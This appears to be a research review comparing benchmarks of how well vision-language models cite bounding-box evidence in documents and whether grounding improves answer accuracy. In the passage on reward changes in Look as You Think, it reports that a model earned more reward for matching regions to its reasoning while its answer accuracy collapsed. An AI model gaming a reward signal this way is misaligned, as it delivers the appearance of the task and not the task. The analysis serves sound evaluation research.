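Suppose a system correctly answers that ferry profit grew by £2.6 million but marks only the 2024 table. Ans is 5. Recall is 0.5, which falls short of 0.6, and with two crucial elements only a recall of 1 would reach it. The response therefore passes if the judge gives a Rel of 4 and fails if the judge gives a 3. The judge's instructions could justify either score, since 4 is for images that contain the core evidence with minor flaws, and 3 is for images that cover most of the evidence but have flaws such as slight misalignment.

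One CiteVQA question asked how much niobium dioxide's energy gap widens between two states. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 electronvolts. Its answer passed Strict Attributed Accuracy with a recall of 0.5 and a relevance mark of 4, even though half of the crucial evidence had no matching box.

The relevance route noticeably raises the scores. GPT-5.4 had an SAA of 59.0% but an average recall of only 31.0%. With that average, at most 52% of its responses can have had a recall of 0.6 or higher, so at least 7% of all responses passed on relevance alone, and the true share is probably higher.

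When Liu and colleagues removed the recall route, the SAA of Qwen3-VL-8B with quotes fell from 22.4% to 19.1%. For the version they had trained to quote better, it fell from 33.8% to 27.4%. The drops came from boxes that matched the reference but did not pass the judge's check.

The judge could also accept wrong boxes, because it sees only the regions the model has cut out. If a system gives the right ferry profit but draws a tight box around "£41.2 million" in the passage about new ships on page 14, the cropped image would not show that the figure refers to something else.

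SAA is also 0 for every wrong answer, whatever the box contains. If the system answers £38.6 million, it scores 0 whether it marks the 2024 table, which would reveal the mistake, or the 2023 table, which would seem to confirm it.

### The attribution hallucination rate

Ma and colleagues introduced the term attribution hallucination, and Liu and colleagues turned it into a rate, the share of good answers that lack adequate evidence:

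AH = *P*(SAA = 0 | Ans ≥ 4)

A good answer with no readable box counts as an attribution hallucination too.

A model can have a higher SAA than another and still have a worse attribution hallucination rate. Suppose that out of 100 questions, model A gives 60 correct answers, 45 of them with adequate evidence. Its SAA is 45% and its attribution hallucination rate is 25%. Model B gives 90 correct answers, 63 of them with adequate evidence, for an SAA of 63% and a rate of 30%. Model B gives more answers that are both correct and supported, but a larger share of its correct answers lack adequate evidence.

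### Checking the judges against people

Ma and colleagues compared two model judges with human experts on 200 random samples. The judges and the experts marked responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with these average marks out of 5:

| Judge | GPT-5.4: relevance | GPT-5.4: answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: relevance | Gemini 3.1 Pro: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.87 | 4.51 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
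| Qwen3-VL-235B (main judge) | 3.08 | 4.42 | 4.12 | 4.57 |
| Human experts | 2.92 | 4.44 | 4.03 | 4.59 |

The largest gap between a model and the experts is 0.16. A Friedman test of whether some judges tend to mark higher or lower than the others showed no significant differences (*p* between 0.14 and 0.53).

This shows that the model judges are not much more generous or severe than people on average, but not that they agree with people on individual responses, which SAA depends on. If an expert gives two responses 5 and 3 and a model judge gives them 3 and 5, the averages are identical but the verdicts are opposite. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the judges and the experts fell on the same side of 4. That agreement matters most for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average relevance mark is almost exactly 4.

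The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, is also one of the 20 models in the test, so it graded its own answers. The comparison with experts didn't include those answers. Liu and colleagues gave the same instructions to a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was not among the models they compared.

Loison and colleagues tested how consistently GPT-5.2, the judge, scored answers in ViDoRe V3. Over five runs on the same answers, the average score was 72.09%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. This consistency doesn't rule out errors that recur in every run.

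### What the scores leave out

None of these scores measures whether giving evidence made the answer more accurate. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, for example, switching from coordinates to quotes raised Qwen3.5-27B's SAA from 16.1% to 51.5% but did not improve its answers.

To measure how boxes affect accuracy, researchers would need answers from the same model without boxes, which the main tests don't collect. In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues told every model to cite its evidence. In DocAttriBench, De Grandis and colleagues set three tasks: giving an answer and a box, drawing the box after receiving the correct answer, and drawing the box without answering.

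## How often do current models cite the right region?

Results vary widely between tests. In CiteVQA (May 2026), the best model gave a good answer with adequate evidence for about three questions in four. In ViDoRe V3 (January 2026), a slightly older model from the same family drew boxes that barely overlapped the ones people had drawn. DocAttriBench (September 2026) tested only open models, and most of them did poorly even with a single page to search. None of the models in these tests came out after May 2026, so newer ones may do better.

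### Long documents: CiteVQA

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged 40.6 pages. For 52% of the questions, the model received one document. For 26%, it received several documents, only one of which was relevant. For the rest, it had to combine evidence from more than one document.

The table gives results for nine of the models. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) requires a good answer and adequate evidence. "Pages found" is recall for the pages with crucial evidence, and "evidence found" is recall for the elements with crucial evidence.

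| Model (CiteVQA, May 2026) | Answer score | SAA | Pages found | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% | 91.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% | 90.3% | 27.4% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1% | 64.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% | 7.7% |
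| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.3 | 17.3% | 60.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5% | 31.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest SAA of any open model. Qwen3.6-Plus, a closed model, answered almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but rarely cited adequate evidence.

GPT-5.4's answer score of 87.1 is an average mark rescaled to 100, not the percentage of questions it answered correctly, so the gap between 87.1 and 59.0 isn't the share of good answers with bad evidence. The breakdown of failures gives a better estimate. Depending on the model, 34.8–51.7% of failures were good answers with evidence on the wrong page or in the wrong element, and another 1–5% were good answers with imprecise boxes. The remaining failures were inadequate answers.

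Good answers with inadequate evidence made up roughly 36–57% of failures. If that range holds for each model, 20–28% of GPT-5.4's good answers lacked adequate evidence, compared with 10–15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55–66% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by drawing better boxes within the page. It found 66.0% of the crucial elements, up from 27.4%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had already drawn a box on 90.3% of the right pages, slightly more than the newer model. Ma and colleagues see failing to reach the right page as more fundamental than failing to draw the right box, which fits the results for the open models but not for the Gemini models.

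Evidence spread over several documents was harder to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the evidence when it had one document and 55.3% when the evidence came from several. Irrelevant documents didn't seem to lower its score, since it found 69.4% when only one of several documents was relevant. GPT-5.4 found 35.9% with one document and 25.7% when the others were irrelevant. The questions differed between conditions, so the extra documents may not be the only cause.

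Page design also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an SAA of 85.0% on academic and technical documents, which tend to have standard layouts, but no model exceeded 63.3% on newspapers, magazines and similar publications. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on calculation questions (82.6%), while models had more trouble with questions that identify a table or figure by its appearance, such as its background colour.

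### How much the image size matters

To test the effect of resolution, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B smaller page images:

| Pixels per page (CiteVQA, May 2026) | Answer score | SAA | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1024 × 1024) | 72.3 | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| Half | 66.8 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| A quarter | 53.5 | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Halving the number of pixels, which shortens each side of the image by only about 30%, cut SAA almost in half but lowered the answer score by less than a tenth. A model can apparently still read much of a page at a resolution too low for it to place boxes accurately.

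Ma and colleagues call the standard image size a saturation point for most current models and expect only marginal gains from larger images. But they didn't test larger images, and scores were still rising steeply at the standard size. Most open models received images no larger than this, so full-size pages might have helped them.

Image size can't explain the whole ranking, though. Like GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus received full-size pages, but it had an SAA of only 17.5%. Seed2.0-Pro received the same reduced images as most open models and reached 44.1%.

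The Gemini models may have had another advantage, because a Gemini model helped build the test. Ma and colleagues name Gemini 3 Flash as an example of the models that collected the evidence for each question, and models from one family may tend to choose the same passages. This advantage can't have been decisive, since Gemini 2.5 Pro found less of the evidence than GPT-5.4 did.

In July 2026, while comparing coordinates with quotes, Liu and colleagues retested five of the open models with the original prompt, and the models again found little of the evidence. Qwen3.5-27B had an SAA of 16.1%, close to the 17.1% that Ma and colleagues had reported for single documents. Its answer score rose from 79.3 to 91.8, perhaps because a different model judged the answers, but the increase hardly affected SAA because so few of its boxes were right.

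### Boxes that people drew: ViDoRe V3

Loison and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Gemini 3 Pro. For each question, the model received the same candidate pages as the human annotators and had to include bounding boxes in the text of its answer. The score is pixel F1, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.065, compared with 0.602 between human annotators. On pages where the annotators largely agreed, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.311 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.208.

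Part of the problem was that the models often marked different pages from the annotators:

| Who marked the page (ViDoRe V3, January 2026) | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Both model and person | 17% | 16% |
| Neither | 46% | 49% |
| Only the model | 10% | 7% |
| Only the person | 26% | 27% |

Loison and colleagues describe the 16–17% as a share of the pages that people marked. But each column adds up to about 100%, so the figures must be shares of all pages. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B marked about 40% of the pages that people marked, and Gemini 3 Pro marked about 37%. Both rates are still low, but more than twice what the paper's wording implies.

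Missed pages explain only part of the low scores. If the averages cover every page that people marked, F1 on the pages that both the model and a person marked would still be only about 0.2. The models often chose the wrong part of the page or drew a box of a very different size.

The test also requires more citations than many readers need, because the prompt calls for all the sections that help answer the question. If Norvane's ferry profit appeared in a table, a letter and a chart on three pages, an annotator might mark all three. A model that cited only the table would then miss two of the three pages, although the analyst could check the answer from the table alone.

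### One page, one region: DocAttriBench

In DocAttriBench, De Grandis and colleagues tested fifteen general-purpose open models and VISA-7B, a model already trained to draw evidence boxes. They also trained three of the general-purpose models on 285,019 further examples. Each of the 10,535 test questions is about a single page, so the models don't have to search for the right one. For nearly all the questions, the evidence is one element on the page.

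The table shows box F1 for each of the three tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged equally over the seven collections in the test:

| Model (DocAttriBench, September 2026) | Answer and box | Box only | Box for a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 17.9 | 22.0 |
| The same model after training | 59.4 | 49.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| The same model after training | 65.6 | 53.6 | 52.2 |
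| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9 | 15.3 | 18.4 |
| The same model after training | 63.9 | 61.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| VISA-7B | 47.7 | 49.6 | 52.0 |

Some of the figures in the last two columns are probably two or three points too high. For the pages taken from VISA's datasets, De Grandis and colleagues report F1 scores for several models that are higher than is possible given the precision and recall they report. The differences between trained and untrained models are much larger than this error.

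Without further training, Qwen3-VL-32B did far better than any other general-purpose model. The larger InternVL3.5-38B scored only 14.0 when it had to give both an answer and a box. Most of the low scores came from boxes in the wrong place. Qwen3-VL-2B also drew many extra boxes, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B often failed to draw a usable one.

De Grandis and colleagues conclude that answering and locating together is harder than locating alone. The untrained models' results in the table support this, but the two trained Qwen models drew better boxes when they also had to answer. On questions from LongDocURL, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.4 when it had to answer and locate, and 46.2 when it only had to locate. Perhaps writing the answer helped it find the relevant part of the page, or perhaps it learned the combined task better.

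Training also helped on the three collections, out of seven, that supplied no training examples. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 19.8 to 69.4 on LongDocURL and from 14.9 to 66.7 on MMLongBench-Doc, but only from 16.8 to 36.8 on the third, a set of web pages.

These gains may overstate how much better the models became at finding evidence. The same process produced most of the training and test boxes, with Docling setting the edges and Qwen2.5-VL-7B choosing the element, so a model could raise its score partly by learning how large Docling's boxes usually are. Even after training, the best model gave both an adequate answer and an adequate box for only 37.0% of questions, compared with 25.4% for the best untrained model.

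### Why the benchmarks disagree

Some models appear in more than one test, which makes the differences easier to see. The three F1 scores follow different formulas, so small differences between columns mean nothing, but some of these are very large:

| Model | CiteVQA (May 2026) | ViDoRe V3 (January 2026) | DocAttriBench, answer and box (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | – | – |
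| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 6.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.8 | – | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 3.2 | 8.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7 | – | 40.4 |

CiteVQA and ViDoRe V3 both find that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B is poor at marking evidence, but they disagree about Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored far higher on CiteVQA than Gemini 3 Pro did on ViDoRe V3. The version probably matters, but it can't be the main reason for the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than Gemini 3 Pro.

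The instructions are a more likely cause. In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the original PDFs and told it to count pages from 1 and give coordinates from 0 to 1000. Loison and colleagues supplied page images, told models to count from 0 and didn't specify a coordinate scale. Gemini 3 Pro often named the page next to the right one, which can reduce the overlap to zero even if the coordinates are perfect.

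Scores also depend on the expected size of the box, since Gemini 3 Pro tends to mark single cells or lines. Ma and colleagues repeatedly warned models that failing to enclose whole elements would affect their score, while the ViDoRe V3 prompt left more room for interpretation. Loison and colleagues think Qwen scored higher than Gemini partly because it drew larger boxes. If so, Qwen's lead is a poor measure of which model is better at finding evidence.

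SAA also overstates some models' citation accuracy, because evidence can pass on the judge's approval alone. This doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, since its box F1 of 58.9 doesn't depend on the judge. It matters much more for weak models. Qwen3.5-9B found only 1.6% of the crucial evidence on CiteVQA, so at most 2.7% of its responses could have passed by matching enough of it. Its SAA was 11.1%, so at least three quarters of its passes depended on the judge. Some of those citations may have pointed to valid evidence elsewhere in the documents, but others may have passed because the judge was lenient.

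The Qwen models' results differ most between CiteVQA and DocAttriBench. Having only one page to search in DocAttriBench must help, but Qwen3-VL-32B did poorly on CiteVQA even when it found the right page. In CiteVQA's single-document setting, it marked 69.0% of the pages that contained crucial evidence but matched only 8.0% of the crucial elements. In DocAttriBench, it matched about 42% of the reference boxes.

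DocAttriBench is easier in other ways too. De Grandis and colleagues removed questions for which no single element clearly stood out, while CiteVQA questions often need several. They also adapted the prompt to the coordinate format each model family had learned, whereas Ma and colleagues used the same format for every model.

*AttriSwarm* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that extra pages cause errors. The study added between 2 and 32 irrelevant pages to a set of CiteVQA questions. As the number grew, so did the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's cited pages that were irrelevant.

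In another test (November 2026), Zhao and colleagues gave the same model either 10 or 20 pages from a search for each of 1,175 CiteVQA questions. Its F1 for choosing the right pages fell from 43.1 with 10 pages to 39.0 with 20. The average overlap between its boxes and the evidence stayed at about 13%, so the extra pages mainly affected which pages it cited.

One proposed remedy is to show each page to a separate copy of the model, which decides whether the page is relevant and marks the evidence. A lead model then combines the results. On a set of questions about slides, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.9 with this system after training, on a measure that multiplies page F1 by box overlap. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B that was shown all the pages at once scored at most 6.5.

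Much of that gain came from the training. Across three models and three datasets, training raised the system's average box overlap by 23 percentage points. Separating the pages alone therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved. This fits the DocAttriBench results, in which most untrained models missed the right region even when given only one page.

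## Does grounding lower the rate of wrong answers about documents?

Grounding an answer means linking it to its source, here with a box around the evidence. The most direct test of whether this makes answers more reliable would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one would learn from boxes. Both would then answer the same new questions, and researchers would check every claim in the answers against the documents. Some of the questions should have no answer in the documents, and each copy should go through several training runs, because a gap of a point or two can arise by chance. A simpler test, with no training, would compare one model's answers to the same questions with and without a request for a box.

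It isn't enough to count right answers, because accuracy, hallucination and refusal can change separately. Suppose the model has page 112 of Norvane's report, and the report never mentions summer bookings:

| Response to the question about 2024 ferry profit | Right figure? | Unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| £41.2 million | Yes | No |
| £41.2 million, thanks to strong summer bookings | Yes | Yes |
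| £38.6 million | No | Yes |
| No answer | No | No |

A model that declines to answer more often will hallucinate less, even if it reads the page no better. A score based only on whether the response contains the right figure doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal.

VISA compared models trained with and without boxes, which is close to the training version of this test. It found no clear benefit from the boxes, but it measured only accuracy.

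### Marking evidence while reasoning

*Look as You Think*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, reports large gains in accuracy. VISA's main model answers first, but the model in this paper reasons first, attaching a page number and a box to each piece of evidence it mentions, and then gives its answer with a final box. For the ferry question, it might mark the heading of the results section, then the table, and then answer. Steps that only calculate or conclude need no box.

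The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, the model learned the format from examples of reasoning with bounding boxes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 1,000 questions from each of VISA's three datasets. The researchers discarded responses that contained less than 80% of the words in the reference answer, then checked the rest by hand and corrected misplaced boxes. This left about 30% of the examples for training, including 264 on single Wikipedia pages and 271 on single pages of scientific papers.

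The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 5% of VISA's training questions. The model wrote six or eight responses to each question, and software scored them with a reward that has four parts:

*R* = *R*(answer) + *R*(steps) + *R*(box) + *R*(format)

- *R*(answer) averages two marks. One is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer or the reference contains the answer, and 0 otherwise. The other is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.
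- *R*(steps) gives half a point if every marked region resembles the text of its reasoning step, with a similarity of at least 0.3 according to a page-search model. It gives another half if no two boxes have an IoU above 0.5. Both halves depend on an *R*(answer) of at least 0.4.
- *R*(box) is 1 if the final box is on the right page and has an IoU above 0.5 with the reference box.
- *R*(format) is 1 for a well-formed response and −1 for any other.

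A perfect response scores 4. If the model marks the right table but answers £38.6 million instead of £41.2 million, one of the two words matches, so *R*(answer) is 0.25. The steps then score nothing, but the box and the format bring the total to 2.25. The rule about overlapping boxes exists because the model otherwise tended to reuse the same large region in step after step.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage of correct boxes in brackets. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer or is part of it.

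| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | One Wikipedia page | Three Wikipedia pages | One paper page | Three paper pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 67.7 | 54.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 |
| Untrained, answer and box | 69.4 (0.8) | 52.5 (1.0) | 43.8 (2.9) | 37.2 (5.6) |
| Untrained, reasoning with boxes | 60.4 (2.2) | 54.9 (11.0) | 36.9 (3.8) | 39.6 (16.2) |
| After the first stage | 67.1 (25.6) | 59.4 (27.8) | 44.7 (27.0) | 46.5 (36.3) |
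| After both stages | 73.6 (53.7) | 64.5 (38.0) | 45.4 (49.9) | 51.2 (46.9) |

The abstract reports that training raised answer scores by an average of 8.23 points over the untrained model. That average was calculated using the better of two trained versions in each column. Each version alone gained an average of 7.95 points.

These gains in accuracy are real, but the boxes may not have caused them. The team didn't train a copy of the model on answers alone. Its comparison model, trained on the same subset of questions by ordinary fine-tuning, also learned to write boxes, so the comparison is between two ways of teaching boxes. One result does not fit the idea that better boxes lead to better answers. When both models had trained on Wikipedia pages and were tested on single pages from papers, the reasoning model got 43.6% of answers right and the comparison model 36.9%, although the reasoning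 model's boxes were slightly worse (10.4% right against 11.5%). The untrained model had scored 43.8% on the same pages.

VISA's 7B model provides similar evidence. In the team's own run on single Wikipedia pages, it gave slightly more correct answers (74.1%) than the reasoning model, with about half as many correct boxes (28.3%). It had trained on far more questions, which may explain why it answered well.

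### What happened when the rewards changed

*Look as You Think* also reports that dropping the reward for steps lowered answer accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 points. A second pass through the training questions on papers raised accuracy by 1.1 points, so part of this effect is about the size of the gain from a little more training.

The researchers then restored the reward for steps and removed the rewards for the answer and the final box, using the answer only to decide whether the steps were rewarded. On single Wikipedia pages, the share of correct boxes fell from 53.7% to 30.4%, but correct answers fell only from 73.6% to 72.7%. On three Wikipedia pages, the share of correct answers fell by 5.5 percentage points.

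With that last condition also removed, the model could earn the step reward regardless of its answer. On three Wikipedia pages, its score for matching regions to reasoning steps rose from 71.8% to 81.7%, the highest of any version, while its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 31.7%. A model can evidently get better at marking regions that fit what it has written while getting much worse at answering the question.

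None of these versions had a reward for the answer and nothing else. That is the one that would show whether the boxes contributed.

When the team asked untrained models for a box along with the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose by about two points on average, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell by about one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes were right at most 5.6% of the time, so finding the evidence can hardly explain its gain. The request may have lengthened its answers, making them more likely to contain the reference answer. Asking for full reasoning with boxes lowered accuracy more in some cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 52.0% on single Wikipedia pages.

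### Learning to decline

In *Look as You Think*, as in VISA, about a fifth of the questions that come with three pages have no source on any of them, and the model should decline to answer. After training, the model declined 356 of 425 such questions on papers and 267 of 578 on Wikipedia.

If the overall score counts these refusals as right answers, as it appears to, they account for 16.5 of the 51.2 points for papers, and the whole 14-point gain over the untrained model could have come from learning to decline. On Wikipedia, refusals account for 8.9 points, so at least three points of the 12-point gain must come from questions whose answers are on the pages. The exact split depends on how often the untrained model declined, which the paper doesn't report.

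These refusals are also the closest the study comes to measuring hallucination. On Wikipedia, when the source page was missing, the model declined 46% of the questions and answered the other 54%. Some of those answers may have been right, from memory or from another page. VISA's 7B model had declined 82.2% of the same kind of question, so the newer model's higher accuracy doesn't mean it hallucinates less. The paper's 65% average, which it calls precision, is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. It doesn't measure how often the model declined questions it could have answered, which also matters.

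Hallucinated reference answers for papers are a further problem. De Grandis and colleagues found them in 10 of the 100 Paper-VISA examples they inspected. A model that answers only from the page could be marked wrong on these questions.

### Giving the model only the right pages

Some researchers have skipped the locating and handed the model the evidence. For CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues compared answers from a whole document with answers from only its relevant pages. For questions with several documents of which one was relevant, they also tried giving the model that document alone. The scores are average marks for answers, out of 100:

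| Model | Whole document → relevant pages | Several documents → the relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 → 84.6 | 73.1 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 → 79.9 | 67.6 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 → 75.2 | 58.4 → 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 → 71.1 | 53.3 → 66.7 |

Giving models the right pages raised scores by 2.0 to 5.3 points, and giving them the right document raised scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. Ma and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that models would answer better if they were better at finding evidence themselves.

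Removing irrelevant pages from the input may reduce wrong answers, but drawing a box does not remove them. When Qwen3-VL-8B draws a box on page 112 of a 186-page document, the other 185 pages are still in its input and can still mislead it. In the experiment, the researchers removed those pages, and they knew which ones to keep because the benchmark records where the evidence is. On its own, Qwen3-VL-8B misses most of the pages with crucial evidence, so a system that kept only the pages it cites would usually discard the answer. A better page search could also deliver much of the same gain without boxes.

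Ma and colleagues also looked at whether responses with better evidence had better answers. They measured evidence quality as the higher of the judge's relevance score and the share of crucial evidence found. Above 30 points out of 100, answers tended to improve as the evidence did, though not steadily. They call this an empirical hint that locating evidence helps a model answer.

The correlation between correct answers and correct evidence could also have more ordinary explanations. Some questions are easier both to answer and to find evidence for. If a model reads the 2023 table by mistake, it gets both the profit and the box wrong. The judge that marks the evidence also receives the model's answer, so a wrong answer might lower the evidence mark. In all three cases, the correlation would appear even if drawing boxes did nothing for accuracy. Changing how models cite evidence is a more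 informative test. When Liu and colleagues had models quote their evidence instead of writing coordinates, the citations improved greatly but the answers hardly changed.

### The right region, and the model's own

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to give models the correct region, and what happens when they have to find it themselves. Its dataset, which Lu and colleagues used to test PreciseDoc-Reasoner under its original name, BBox-DocVQA, has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers. Before anyone wrote a question, annotators marked the complete units on each page, such as a table with its title and notes. Experts wrote the questions and chose the units needed to answer each one. An answer counts as right if at least three of five model judges accept it.

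In one experiment, the models received the whole paper, only the right pages, or only the right regions. These are the percentages of right answers for five of them:

| Model | Whole paper | Right pages | Right regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| InternVL3-38B | 10.2 | 48.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.0 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 81.4 | 85.2 |

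Most of the improvement comes from getting to the right page. Narrowing from the page to the region added 5.6 points on average for the twelve untrained models, with a range of 1.2 to 16.0. The lowest scores for whole papers look suspicious and may partly reflect shrunken or truncated input, since the papers average 24 pages and Qwen3-VL-8B did far better on CiteVQA's longer documents. Qwen3.5-27B still got 23% of the questions wrong when it had exactly the right regions, and locating evidence better would not fix those errors.

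In the other experiment, each model received the right pages and drew its own boxes. Software cut out the boxed regions, and Qwen3.5-27B answered from the cut-outs alone, which is the strictest form of locating before answering.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 69.7% of the questions correctly from the full pages but only 51.3% with its own boxes, a drop of about 18 points. Perfect boxes would have raised its full-page score by seven points. The best boxes from any model came from a version of GLM-4.6V-Flash trained on the dataset, and they brought Qwen's score to only 52.8%.

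To match the 69.7% accuracy Qwen3.5-27B gets from full pages, the boxes would have to capture all the evidence for roughly 90% of the questions. This estimate (69.7 / 77.0) assumes that the model answers 77% of questions correctly when the cut-outs contain all the evidence, and none when they miss some. Under the same assumption, the model's own boxes captured all the evidence for about 67% of the questions.

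In this experiment, better boxes led to better answers. InternVL3-38B's boxes had a mean IoU of 0.05 and led to 5% correct answers, while GPT-5.2's had a mean IoU of 0.32 and led to 41%. The link here is surely causal, because the answering model sees only what is inside the boxes. But all of these systems did worse than a model that reads the full page. A developer could avoid most of the loss by supplying the full page along with the cut-out, although the model could then answer from other parts of the page.

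Yu and colleagues also trained two models on about 30,000 automatically generated questions, with separate versions for answering and for drawing boxes. On the right pages, training to answer improved Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from 60.5% to 69.4% and GLM-4.6V-Flash's from 72.0% to 78.4%. Practice at answering can apparently raise a score by six to nine points, which is about what *Look as You Think* gained from training on answers and boxes together. A before-and-after comparison may therefore not show whether the boxes contributed to a gain.

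### Regions picked by the search step

*RegionRAG*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, uses the retriever instead of the answering model to locate the relevant parts of a page. The retriever divides each page into small patches and scores how well each patch matches the question. It keeps the patches that score above a threshold, groups those that are close together, and draws the smallest rectangle around each group. An ordinary vision-language model, with no extra training, then answers from the cropped rectangles instead of the full pages.

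The paper reports an average gain of 3.56 points in answer accuracy over five tests. The gain is very uneven:

| Test | Right answers from whole pages | Right answers from regions |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivQA (figures from papers) | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 46.9% | 63.2% |
| PlotQA (charts) | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| SlideVQA (slides) | 62.8% | 64.0% |

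Almost all of it comes from the infographics. On the other four tests, the average gain was 0.4 points.

The main reason is probably that the experiment limited each image to the number of pixels in a 512 by 512 square. Under that limit, page 112 of Norvane's report would shrink to about 35% of its original width and height, and the figures in the table would be hard to read. The table cut out on its own would keep about 87%. Infographics are often large and full of small print, so they lose the most from shrinking. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for why regions found by the search beat even the correct full infographic (63.8% against 51.4%). The advantage narrows when the limit rises to 1,024 by 1,024.

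They also argue that irrelevant material distracts the model, but the evidence for this is more mixed. When the model received the top four search results instead of one, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 47.9% with full infographics at the 512 limit, but rose from 59.2% to 63.8% with regions. On DocVQA and SlideVQA, however, accuracy also rose with four full pages.

The masking experiment by De Grandis and colleagues helps separate the two explanations because it hid the rest of the page without enlarging the relevant region. Masking had a small benefit on average, but on two of the seven collections it made the correct answer less probable for both models tested. On a single page, then, being able to read small text seems to matter more than having less to look at.

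*RegionRAG* avoids the heavy losses in *SciEGQA* partly because it discards less of each page. It passes on regions from four search results, which together use 71% as many tokens as the full pages, so one badly placed rectangle rarely removes all the evidence. Another reason is that more than half of the *SciEGQA* questions need several regions at once. *RegionRAG* is therefore good evidence for locating evidence first when images have to be small, but it has little relevance to products that show the model full-size pages and ask it for a box afterwards.

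### Answers before and after training on boxes

Training on boxes is the remaining route to better answers, and DocAttriBench has the largest before-and-after comparison. De Grandis and colleagues asked the three models they trained for an answer and a box each time. The table shows simple averages over the seven collections in the test, out of 100:

| Model | Answer accuracy before | Answer accuracy after | Box F1 before | Box F1 after |
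|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | 61.5 | 9.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 58.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.2 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 63.9 |

The three models became four to seven times better at marking the evidence, but one became slightly better at answering questions and the other two became slightly worse.

The averages hide large changes on individual datasets. After training, all three models answered better on VisualMRC (by 5.9 to 8.3 points) and LongDocURL (by 3.0 to 7.2), and worse on DocVQA and MMLongBench-Doc. The biggest change was on DocVQA, where InternVL3.5-8B's answer score fell from 70.3 to 51.4 while its box score rose from 22.0 to 69.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer score improved most on VisualWebBench, a set of web pages, rising from 61.4 to 73.9, but its box score improved least there, from 7.7 to 30.7. The answer and box scores did not rise together, although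 they should have if learning to locate evidence made these models better readers.

We can't conclude from these results that boxes do harm, because too much else changed in training and no copy of the models was trained on the same answers without boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had rewritten short training answers as full sentences, so the models learned a new style of answering along with the boxes. The only model to improve was Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, perhaps because it was learning from its own phrasing. Also, only about a third of the training examples required an answer. The rest required only a box, so the models were trained far more on drawing boxes than on answering.

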